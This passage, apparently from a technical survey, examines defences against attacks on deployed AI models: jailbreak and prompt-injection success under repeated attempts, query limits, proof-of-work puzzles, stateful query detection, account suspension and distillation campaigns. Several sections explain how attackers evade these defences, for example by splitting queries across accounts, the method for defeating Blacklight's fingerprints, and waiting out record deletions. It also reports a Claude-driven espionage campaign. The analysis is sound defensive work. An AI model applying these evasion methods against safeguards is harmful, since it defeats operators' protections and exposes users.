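Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a similar law from the differences between requests. They assume that each request has its own chance of success, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. If an operator has measured the success rate after *n* attempts, the rate after a larger number *N* is then approximately

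ASR(*N*) = 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n* / *N*)^α.

The number α is small when many requests are almost never answered. If 40 per cent of requests are answered within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 70 per cent will be answered within 1,000.

Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. An operator can therefore estimate how often attacks would succeed under a generous query limit without running thousands of them. But testing each attack once isn't enough. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

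Their model assumes attempts are independent, but a human attacker learns from each refusal. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also disputes that success follows a clean power law. That disagreement probably matters little for a cap of 20 or 50 attempts, but more for forecasts for thousands of attempts.

### Repeated attempts at prompt injection

AI companies have started to publish success rates for repeated prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's own tests of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a newer benchmark. Gray Swan, Anthropic and two government institutes developed the newer benchmark after Claude models had nearly reached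 the best possible score on the old one, according to TechFeed.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, without added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code in a restricted setting | 0% | 0% after 200 |
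| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

Only results from the same test are comparable. For Opus 4.5, stopping an attacker after ten attempts instead of 100 would have nearly halved the success rate. With the more recent models, the choice of model matters more than the cap. Attacks succeeded less often against Opus 5 in 15 attempts than against GPT-5.6 Sol in one, so even limiting attackers to one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol would not have made up the difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes that model as the company's most robust yet on the newer benchmark.

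A model's vulnerability can also depend on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts when writing code, but attackers usually succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Additional safeguards lowered their success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent, which is still too high for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

Query limits also do little to cap prompt injections, because the attacker may not have an account with the operator. Someone who sends the same malicious email to 1,000 people gets 1,000 attempts, none of which count towards a limit on the attacker's queries. If each attempt succeeded at Opus 5's rate of 0.2 per cent, about two would work. A query limit would slow down only an attacker who uses an account to practise.

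### Making revealing queries more expensive

A flat limit counts all queries equally, although some reveal far more about a model than others. Dziedzic and colleagues propose requiring users to perform computation in exchange for answers, and increasing the amount as their queries reveal more.

The user's computer has to complete a proof of work, a puzzle that takes some time to solve but that the server can check almost instantly. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed the idea in the early 1990s to fight junk mail, and Bitcoin uses a similar puzzle. In the version for AI services, the server sends the user a string of characters, and the user's computer has to find a second string to add to the end so that a hash function gives a result that starts with a certain number of zeros. A hash function turns any text into a random-looking number, and nobody knows a better way to find the second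 string than trying one after another.

If the result must start with *k* zeros in binary, the computer needs 2*ᵏ* tries on average. Twenty zeros take about a million tries, and each additional zero doubles the work. The original puzzle counted zeros in hexadecimal notation, where each one multiplies the work by 16. Five zeros usually took less than a second, but seven could take more than eight minutes. Dziedzic and colleagues switched to binary so that the operator could set the waiting time more precisely.

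To decide how hard the puzzle should be, the operator first estimates how much each answer reveals about its training data. It trains extra models on that data (250 in some of the tests) and has them vote on each query. The answer reveals little about any particular training example if nearly all the models agree, and more if they are divided.

The estimate comes from differential privacy, a branch of mathematics that measures how much an answer discloses about the data behind it. It imagines adding random noise to the votes and asks how likely the noise is to change the winner. With two classes and a difference of *v* votes between them, the probability is

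½ erfc(*v* / 2σ),

where σ is the size of the noise and erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 towards 0 as its input grows from zero. With σ = 10, as in the tests with 250 models, a vote of 240 to 10 has practically no chance of changing. A vote of 130 to 120 has a 24 per cent chance, so the query behind it costs the user more.

The server adds up these costs for each user and compares the total with what an honest user would normally reach after the same number of queries. If the two differ by *x*, the puzzle should take time proportional to 1.0075*ˣ*, which doubles whenever *x* grows by about 93. The user gets the model's unaltered answer after solving the puzzle.

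Because *x* is the size of the difference in either direction, this formula has the odd side effect of giving harder puzzles to users whose queries reveal unusually little. In a test with handwritten digits, one attack's queries revealed slightly less than the honest user's but still took longer, 91 seconds instead of 84.

### What the puzzles cost attackers and honest users

Dziedzic and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack on several small image classifiers. These are some of the results for CIFAR-10, where the original model classified 95.6 per cent of the test pictures correctly:

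| Who sends the queries | Number of queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
| Attacker using MixMatch | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
| Attacker using pictures from another collection | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Attacker using DataFree | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

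The puzzles slowed honest use by 3 to 23 per cent across three datasets, well below the doubling in time that Dziedzic and colleagues had set as their limit. Some attacks took over 100 times as long, but the DataFree attack took only about five times as long on one dataset.

The most successful attack in the table, MixMatch, was hardly affected. Its queries look like an honest user's because they are the same kind of picture. The attacker improves the copied model by also training it on more pictures, without querying the original model on them. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that an attacker may be unable to collect suitable pictures. That is a fair point for medical scans, but much less so for the everyday objects in CIFAR-10.

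Even the large increases are modest in absolute terms. An attacker who has to run one computer for 24 hours may not mind, and can rent several to finish sooner. Faster hardware solves the puzzles more quickly, so a customer with an old laptop would wait longer than an attacker with a server. The puzzles also waste electricity. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest an alternative in which the user's processor proves that it has waited, instead of solving a puzzle.

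The honest users in the tests were simulated and always sent pictures from the dataset the model was built for. Real customers often send unusual pictures. A clinic whose camera produces darker pictures than those in the training data might get harder puzzles for that reason alone, and the tests don't show how often this would happen.

Attackers can also reduce the work they face by splitting their queries between accounts, because the difficulty depends on each user's total. Under the exponential formula, one account with a difference of 1,000 would get a puzzle about 1,760 times as hard as an account with no difference. If 20 accounts each had a difference of 50, each puzzle would be only about 1.5 times as hard, and all 20 together would take about 29 times as much work. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty for each query separately, so that extra accounts would not reduce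 the total work, but they left building and testing this to later work.

A later defence for encoders, *Bucks for Buckets* (B4B, 2023), transforms the answers differently for each account. This makes it harder for an attacker to combine answers from several accounts, but the operator no longer returns the model's original output.

### Where limits fail

Some attacks need so few queries that no reasonable limit would stop them. When Hughes and colleagues sent jailbreaks again that had worked once, the model gave a harmful answer about 20 per cent of the time. If every attempt had that chance, an attacker with a ready-made jailbreak would succeed 49 per cent of the time within three attempts and 89 per cent within ten. Honest users often rephrase a question more than three times. The operator could count only refused requests toward the limit, but doctors and security researchers may regularly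 get refusals in their work.

Query limits also do little against attackers who prepare their inputs offline on another model. Pang and colleagues note that doctored pictures made this way don't always fool the target, especially if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. But the attacker can prepare several. If each picture had a one in ten chance of working, sending ten would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

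Heavy users are the main reason operators can't set very low limits. A photo agency that uploads 10,000 pictures a day needs about 417 queries an hour, over 20 times the limit in the earlier examples. The operator could give such customers a higher limit, but an attacker might then pose as one of them.

The operator could also set a single query limit for the whole service, so that opening more accounts would not give an attacker more queries in total. But the attacker could then use up the shared limit and lock out honest customers.

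## Rejecting queries that belong to a recognised attack

An operator who has recognised an evasion attack can use stateful detection to refuse the attack's queries while still answering other users. The service stores a compact record of each query and refuses any new query that is too similar to an earlier one. A query limit, by contrast, slows an attacker without examining what the queries contain.

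### How refusal stops an attack

Suppose an attacker wants a face recognition system to mistake a stranger for Alice, and sends 100 noisy copies of the stranger's portrait in each round. One copy might get a score of 0.023 for Alice and another 0.018. The attacker can compare all 100 scores to learn which changes raise the score, which no single score would reveal.

With stateful detection, the service answers the first copy and stores a record of it, then refuses the other 99 because they are almost identical. The attacker now has one score and nothing to compare it with. Guessing a direction doesn't help much, because the finished picture has to stay close to the original portrait, so the next picture will also resemble the last one and be refused. The service would answer queries with very different pictures, but those answers would reveal little about how to alter this portrait.

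Refusal works only if the service catches most of the attack's queries. If it missed half of the copies, the attacker would still get 50 scores per round and could send twice as many copies to make up for the scores it was refused.

### How many accounts an attack uses up

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed what they believed was the first defence of this kind against evasion attacks. Their defence cancels the attacker's account instead of refusing single queries. An encoder turns each picture into 256 numbers, placing pictures that look alike close together. For each new query, the service measures the average distance to the 50 most similar queries from the same user, and cancels the account if that distance falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of the ordinary pictures in the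 training data.

An attacker can open a new account and continue, so they measured how many accounts an attack uses up before it succeeds. They tested this on CIFAR-10, with a service that returned only the name of a class:

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Accounts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, which estimates gradients | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary, which follows the border between two classes | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
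| NES, with random changes in brightness | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| NES, with alterations from a neural network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary, with alterations from a neural network | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Attack through a small local copy of the model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The two unmodified attacks lost an account about every 51 queries. That is as fast as the detector can react, since it needs 50 earlier queries for its comparison.

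In the next three rows, the attacker knows about the detector and tries to disguise each query so that the classifier gives the same answer but the detector treats it as a different picture. Changing the brightness did not make an account last any longer, but a neural network trained to produce disguises made each account last about 138 queries. The encoder still helped against this network, because the detector that used it caught the attack 97 times, while a simpler detector that compared raw pixels caught it only 12 times.

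The attack in the last row usually fails, even though it appears to need the fewest resources. Every attempt takes 8,192 queries, so an attacker who kept trying would use nearly 600 accounts per success. The attack also targets only the next most likely class, not one the attacker chooses.

Whether 97 accounts is a serious obstacle depends on the attacker. The campaigns Anthropic described used about 24,000 accounts, enough for almost 250 such pictures.

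An attacker could also keep one account and avoid detection by waiting. If the service stores queries for 100 hours and the attacker pauses before each of the 97 detections, the attack takes over a year. If the service instead stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push them out by sending 10,000 random pictures before each detection. Chen and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $1,500 at Google's prices, compared with $20 without the defence. That is still not much to pay for a picture that gets someone into a bank account. Both the time and the cost are calculations that assume the attacker always knows which query would trigger the detector.

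The defence also can't stop an attacker who will accept any mistake. The classifier in the tests got 8 per cent of ordinary pictures wrong, so an attacker would normally find a mistake by trying about 13 of them.

### Blacklight

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the attacker can always get more accounts, so it compares each query with earlier queries from all users and refuses those that match.

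Blacklight compares short fingerprints of pictures, because comparing whole pictures would be too slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one large photograph with a million others. A small colour photograph consists of 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 255. Blacklight first rounds these to steps of 50, so that tiny changes mostly disappear. It then puts the values in a row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs. It applies a hash function to each run together with a secret number, and keeps the top 50 results in numerical order as the fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match any single stored fingerprint, Blacklight refuses the query.

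Suppose an attacker changes ten widely spaced values by enough to move each into a different step. Each value lies in 20 windows, so 200 of the 3,053 hashes change, and about 46 of the 50 in the fingerprint should still match. Without the secret number, the attacker can't work out which windows' hashes are in the fingerprint.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five kinds of attack on four image datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet, which contains large photographs in 1,000 classes. Blacklight detected every attack, usually after two to seven queries, although the Boundary attack took 19 to 48. When Blacklight refused the queries it had flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, one version of NES normally needed about 1,960 queries to succeed. Blacklight flagged 98.4 per cent of them, which would leave the attacker with about 31 answers. It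 wrongly flagged less than 0.1 per cent of ordinary test images.

The result means less for handwritten digits, where four of the five attacks failed more than half the time even without a defence.

Li and colleagues also tested the 2019 detector against an attacker who keeps querying after each detection. It flagged less than 2 per cent of the queries, and between 78 and 100 per cent of attacks succeeded. The detector flags so few queries because it clears its history after each alarm and then needs another 50 queries, so it can flag at most one in 51. Chen and colleagues expected the attacker to lose an account with every alarm, while Li and colleagues treat accounts as free. Anthropic's figures suggest that the second assumption is safer for a large online service.

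That is one of their reasons for preferring refusal to bans. The other is that a ban heavily punishes an honest user for a false alarm, while a refusal withholds only one answer. They also considered sending misleading answers, but thought this would take much more computation.

Blacklight deletes its records regularly, for example once a day, to save space. An attacker could stop at each refusal and resume after the next deletion. In a test of this strategy, the fastest attack needed an average of 1,092 deletions, or about three years at one deletion a day.

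### Malware classifiers

Malware classifiers, by contrast, typically receive a list of yes-or-no features, such as which system functions a program calls and which permissions it requests. An attacker can't change these features slightly, so they copy features from harmless programs into the malicious one until the classifier accepts it. Two successive queries may differ by hundreds of features, so a detector that looks only for similar queries can miss the attack.

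*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) combines several signs of an attack. The system checks how similar a query is to earlier ones, how many features it shares with them, and whether it has an unusually large number of features. It also uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a query and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary programs, so it rebuilds unusual combinations of features poorly. A second model turns these signs into a decision. In the tests, the autoencoder's error influenced that decision the most, and similarity influenced it much less.

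Attackers who could see only the classifier's verdicts evaded it in at least 60 per cent of cases under most of the earlier stateful defences, but in no more than about 18 per cent under MalProtect. With access to the training data, attackers evaded MalProtect in about 20 per cent of cases. Rashid and Such also tested an attacker who knew how MalProtect worked and removed some features in each round to look more normal. This did not increase evasion significantly, but it was only one strategy and another might do better.

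When MalProtect detects an attack, it replies that the submitted program is malware instead of openly refusing the query, which keeps the attacker from learning that a defence is in place. This makes false positives more harmful. A developer who submits several versions of a harmless app could be wrongly told that it is malware, whereas with a refusal the developer would at least know that something had gone wrong.

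### Honest queries that look alike

A defence that compares queries has to decide how similar is too similar. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, show that this one choice determines both how many attacks the defence detects and how many honest users it refuses. Let *H*(*x*) be the stored record of picture *x*, δ the attacker's alteration, and τ the largest distance at which two records count as a match. Then

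detection rate = P(‖*H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* + δ)‖ ≤ τ), and false positive rate = P(‖*H*(*x*₁) − *H*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ τ),

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two honest pictures. Raising τ can only increase both probabilities. The attacker can add more noise, which makes δ larger and detection less likely at the same τ. But Hooda and colleagues also found that more noise gives the attacker a worse estimate of the direction to move in, so this form of evasion has a price.

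The formula applies to one pair of pictures, but a busy service compares each query with many stored ones. If two unrelated pictures matched once in a billion comparisons, a service with a million stored records would still refuse about one legitimate query in a thousand. Keeping records for longer makes it harder for an attacker to wait out the defence but produces more false positives.

The trade-off is manageable when honest users' pictures have little in common. It is much worse for a shop that submits one frame per second from a fixed camera, because two successive frames may differ less than two queries in an attack. Any threshold τ that catches the attacker then also blocks the shop.

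In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested Blacklight on 100 sequences of successive camera frames. With its standard settings, it flagged all 100 in the CIFAR-10 test and 96 in the ImageNet test. When they adjusted the settings until it flagged none of the sequences, it caught only 53 of 100 attacks in the CIFAR-10 test and 41 of 100 in the ImageNet test. The argument that an honest user loses only one answer to a refusal therefore fails for a customer who sends such frames, because that customer might lose nearly all of their answers.

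### Attackers who know about the defence

Blacklight's perfect record ended with OARS, an attack that Ryan Feng and colleagues published in 2023 in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. OARS first sends test queries to find out how much noise is needed to avoid a refusal, then adds that much to the queries of an ordinary attack. When Lee and colleagues repeated it against Blacklight, two versions succeeded on 35 and 55 per cent of ImageNet pictures, but neither succeeded on CIFAR-10. These percentages are rough because the researchers used only 20 pictures from each collection.

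Lee and colleagues also found a simpler way around Blacklight. They divide the picture into blocks as long as Blacklight's window and shift one randomly chosen value in each block by a full rounding step. Most windows then contain a changed value, so most of the hashes change. The attacker needs to know the window's width and the step size, but can estimate both by trial and error.

Their own defence tries to distinguish attacks from camera frames by how the model's answers change over time. It first groups similar queries, using random rounding to make the comparison harder to predict. Once a group has at least 15 queries, it tracks the score of the class the model gave the first picture across the whole group. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so this score tends to drift in one direction. In the camera footage they tested, it moved up and down without a pattern. The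 defence uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test, to check whether earlier scores help predict later ones.

This defence flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 100 camera sequences on both collections. When Lee and colleagues hid attacks among thousands of other pictures, it still caught practically every attack, but on ImageNet it wrongly flagged an average of 6 per cent of legitimate queries, and 9 per cent in the worst case. Real footage might also cause more false alarms than the camera sequences they used. If a person walks slowly towards a camera, the model's score for "person" may rise steadily, much as it would in an attack.

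OARS never succeeded against the new defence within 50,000 queries. But Lee and colleagues tested only the first stage, which groups similar queries, against this attack. The second stage clears groups whose scores show no pattern, so an attacker might not have to avoid the first stage. Sending each round's queries in random order, or mixing in similar pictures the attack doesn't need, might hide the pattern well enough, but they didn't test this.

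Other recent defences also focus on attackers who adapt. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) is designed to counter adaptive attacks that use the model's scores. It cites *Mind the Gap* (2025), a method that analyses how an attacker updates the queries.

### How far this works for language models

Li and colleagues left language to later work, although their fingerprinting method came from work on text. Programmers had long used similar fingerprints to find plagiarised code and spam. Such a fingerprint could recognise a malicious email sent to 1,000 users of the same AI assistant, or a published jailbreak that many people copy word for word.

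Comparing queries with earlier ones would not catch a request that the attacker has rewritten. An evasion attack on a picture has to stay close to the original, but a jailbreak does not. "How do I make this poison?" can become a scene in a novel or a question from a worried parent that shares almost no words with the original. The first attempt may also succeed, and the service has no earlier attempt to compare it with.

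Comparing the meaning of requests instead of their wording would catch more of these attempts. TwinGate, described earlier, works roughly this way. But honest requests are often similar in meaning too. Thousands of students ask about the same homework problem, and a company's software may send the same long instructions with every customer's question. Like the shop with the camera, these users could be mistaken for attackers.

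Stateful detection works against model extraction when the attacker creates each new query by slightly altering an earlier one, as some methods for copying image classifiers do. Hooda and colleagues cite a defence called SEAT that forced an attacker to use up to 65 accounts to copy one model. But an attacker with a large supply of ordinary pictures doesn't need to send similar queries, and neither does a rival firm that asks a chatbot a different programming question each time.

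## Suspending accounts and checking who the users are

When an operator can't tell from the queries alone which ones belong to an attack, it can act against the accounts that send them. Suspension ends all use of an account, harmful or not, so an operator can try milder steps first and go further as the evidence grows.

| Step | Effect on an attacker | Cost to an honest user flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
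| Warning | Shows that the operator has noticed something | Some worry |
| Closer monitoring | None at first, but the operator may learn the goal and find other accounts | Less privacy |
| Weaker model or fewer functions | Withholds the most valuable answers | Worse answers |
| Identity check | Makes each account harder to get | Time and personal data |
| Suspension | Ends use of the account | Loss of the service and perhaps of stored work |
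| Block on linked accounts | Removes many accounts at once | The same loss, for everyone wrongly linked |

A warning may be enough for a student who wants to see what a chatbot will refuse, but it gives a professional attacker a reason to change methods. Monitoring doesn't alert the attacker, but it lets the attack continue. Letting it continue for another day may be acceptable when someone is copying a model, but not when the next answer could contain instructions for a weapon.

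The right step also depends on whose account it is. The owner of a stolen key is a victim, so replacing the key matters more than suspending the account. Lee cites the security firm Pillar Security, which set up decoy AI services and recorded about 972 attack sessions a day over 40 days. Attackers took nine minutes to start using an exposed access key.

### Weaker models and verified access

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 falls back to a different model when its safeguards detect a distillation attempt or certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes Anthropic as saying that users can see when this happens, though they can't see some other limits on the model.

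Falling back to a weaker model works better against some goals than others. Someone copying the model gets answers that are less useful as training data. Someone seeking help with a weapon gets any help from a model that knows less about the subject. An attacker altering a picture to fool a classifier would be working against the weaker model, but the finished picture might still fool the original.

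Because the fallback is visible, an honest user can rephrase the question or complain, but an attacker can also reword a request until it no longer triggers the fallback. The operator could count how many fallbacks each account triggers and look more closely at accounts that trigger several.

Some honest users need the help that a fallback withholds. A penetration tester, for example, breaks into computer systems at the owner's request to find weaknesses. With verified access, the operator keeps sensitive functions off by default and turns them on for users who show who they are and why they need them. The operator might ask for an identity document, the name of an employer and a description of the project. If a user misuses the functions, the operator has a name to investigate, which makes punishment a more credible threat.

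Anthropic says that attackers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programs for education, security research and startups, and that it has made verification stricter for all three. It does not say how many impostors the stricter checks stopped.

A check at sign-up also doesn't show who uses the account later. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports that security experts at Google and other firms say Chinese companies acquire thousands of individual accounts on black or grey markets. The original owners may have passed every check honestly.

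Operators can make it harder to collect accounts by limiting how many can share something that is hard to obtain in bulk, such as a payment card. If a company allowed three accounts per card, an attacker with 20,000 accounts would need almost 6,700 cards. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) describes a limit that OpenAI introduced around 2 November 2026 on paid accounts that share one device or payment card. OpenAI's new usage policies, due to take effect on 20 November, also require approval for intermediaries that provide access to its models.

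### Finding accounts that belong together

Closing one account achieves little if the same party runs thousands of others, so operators look for signs that accounts are connected. Anthropic says the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, showed identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It also compared IP addresses, which identify connections to the internet, and request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request. It says it used the metadata to trace the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. In another campaign, Anthropic says, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI, another Chinese AI company.

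Most of these signs are weak evidence individually but strong evidence in combination. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the odds of two random accounts belonging to the same campaign are 1 to 100,000. If a shared payment card is 2,000 times as common within a campaign as between unrelated accounts, finding one raises the odds to 1 to 50, which is still low because families and companies share cards too. If the accounts also send bursts of requests at the same moments, and this is 500 times as common within a campaign, the odds rise to 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 per cent.

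This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent, which is false for two colleagues who share a company card and both start work at nine.

Mistakes can also spread from one account to the next. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares a network with C, an operator that closes every connected account will close C only because it shares a network with B, and that network might belong to a university with 30,000 students.

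Some evidence comes from outside the operator's service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* connects two groups of accounts involved in covert political campaigns through their activity on the social network X. A ChatGPT account from the first group wrote a post about alleged hacking by US intelligence agencies, and apparently fake X accounts from the second group reposted it. X accounts from both groups also quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. The quoting accounts dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers.

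### The distillation campaigns

The best field evidence on suspensions comes from adversarial distillation, because AI companies have published figures for several campaigns. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed the three campaigns mentioned earlier to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic now counted seven China-based labs, including Alibaba and Xiaomi. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives another figure for Moonshot from the same report.

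| Company Anthropic blames | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | What the campaign sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (reported in February) | Over 150,000 | Not given | Reasoning, graded answers, and harmless versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot (reported in February) | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Use of tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax (reported in February) | Over 13 million | Not given | Coding and use of tools |
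| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 | Abilities for its Qwen models |
| Moonshot (ten days, reported in September) | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Claude's answers to Moonshot's own customers |

These figures and attributions are Anthropic's own. China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected similar US accusations as groundless, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

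The campaigns differed widely in how much traffic each account carried. In the last row's campaign, each account relayed an average of about 56 requests in ten days, so losing one hardly mattered. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If all 3,500 accounts were active that day, each handled about 850 on average, and closing one would have hurt the attacker much more. Accounts that busy should also be easier to spot, yet Anthropic still counted 151 million exchanges over the three months.

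Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies in the February report got around this restriction by using proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another took its place. The law and policy site Just Security says the replacements appeared "within hours", a detail that isn't in Anthropic's post.

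Attackers also adapted quickly to changes in the service. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic discovered the campaign before it ended, but doesn't say whether it had already found the accounts by then and left them open to watch them. Either way, reviewing suspicious accounts once a week would have been too slow to protect the new model. An operator could instead make new accounts wait before they can use a new model, though honest new users would have to wait too.

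### What it costs to replace accounts

If the operator closes each account after *T* days on average, an attacker who wants to keep *N* accounts open has to obtain *N* / *T* new ones a day. A network of 20,000 accounts would need 2,000 new ones a day if each lasted ten days, and 20,000 a day if each lasted only one.

If an account costs *c* dollars and answers *q* queries before the operator closes it, replacing accounts adds *c* / *q* dollars to the price of each query. With made-up numbers, a $10 account that answers 1,000 queries adds one cent per query, or $10,000 for a million queries. If the operator closed each account after 100 queries, the same million would cost an extra $100,000. Stricter sign-up that doubles the price of an account has the same effect as faster detection that halves the number of queries it answers, and doing both quadruples the added cost.

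Nobody outside these networks knows how many accounts an attacker can lose before giving up. Lee's simulated attackers abandon a campaign once they have lost 70 per cent of their accounts, but that threshold is an assumption of the simulation. Real attackers who replace lost accounts within hours might never reach it.

The later campaigns suggest that suspensions and stricter verification didn't end the copying. Alibaba's campaign began about three months after Anthropic announced the stricter checks, and was more than nine times the size of the three February campaigns combined. Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek in both reports, and in September accused them of routing live customer conversations through Claude instead of sending bulk queries. They appear to have changed methods after the first bans, but the September report covers a period that overlaps with the February campaigns,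 so the order of events isn't certain.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99 per cent less data. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* explains that this figure is based on the number of "reasoning tokens" extracted, which are pieces of the text that Claude writes while working out an answer. Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

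Besides banning accounts, Anthropic restricted how reasoning data can move between accounts, blocked extraction attempts with a two-stage classifier, capped the usage of persistent abusers and billed them for blocked queries, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The published figures don't separate the effects of these measures. Anthropic can count only the distillers it recognises, so the fall would look larger than it was if some distillers had found a way to avoid detection.

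### OpenAI's response in July 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record a model produces while working on a task. The earliest activity OpenAI found dates from the first week of July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that matched an extraction pattern, an average of about four each, which is too few for any ordinary query limit to have stopped them.

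OpenAI then searched for related prompts and found a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. It says it had fully disrupted the cluster by 28 July. Its response combined action against accounts with technical repairs and outside help:

- It banned or restricted the fraudulent accounts.
- It strengthened its controls on sign-up and infrastructure.
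- It expanded its monitoring for related networks.
- It worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts that reached its models through their services.
- It fixed a flaw that had let users recover hidden reasoning by replaying it in another conversation, and added checks on the models' output.
- It shared its findings with governments and with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

OpenAI attributes a core group of the users to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this. It didn't need the attribution to close the accounts.

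"Fully disrupted" is OpenAI's own judgement. Tom's Hardware notes that the company doesn't say how many extraction attempts succeeded or how many of the users had links to Moonshot. Enforcement also continued. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that during 2026 OpenAI acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation, and that the pace rose considerably over the summer. The rise could be due to more attackers, better detection or the same attackers returning with new accounts.

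### Weapons research, espionage and propaganda

Providers also usually ban the accounts of people who use a language model for other harmful purposes. One case in Anthropic's September report concerns a researcher in a region where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, the researcher reached Claude through rented servers and spent weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals.

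Anthropic banned the accounts involved and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. The published report doesn't cover whether the researcher came back or how much useful help Claude had already given. The second question matters more for this kind of goal, because a ban prevents further answers but can't undo several weeks of planning. Users can also easily avoid a regional block by renting servers, because the operator then sees the server's location instead of the user's.

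Automated attacks leave less time to respond. Lee cites Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, its label for a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign and made thousands of requests, often several per second. People intervened only four to six times. At two requests per second, an account can send 7,200 in the hour it might take an employee to look at an alert. An operator facing such an attack may have to pause the account automatically and have a person review the decision afterwards.

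Some attackers return. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a covert influence campaign, probably of Russian origin, that resumed after OpenAI had acted against it. Companies can report such cases only if they recognise the returning user, and an attacker who comes back with a different payment card, network and writing style looks like a new customer.

Threat reports therefore describe operators' actions in much more detail than the results. In the September report, Anthropic says that in each case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared what it knew with authorities and other companies. To judge those results, an outsider would also need to know how many of the banned users returned, how long they took and whether they eventually reached their goal.

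### Honest users who lose their accounts

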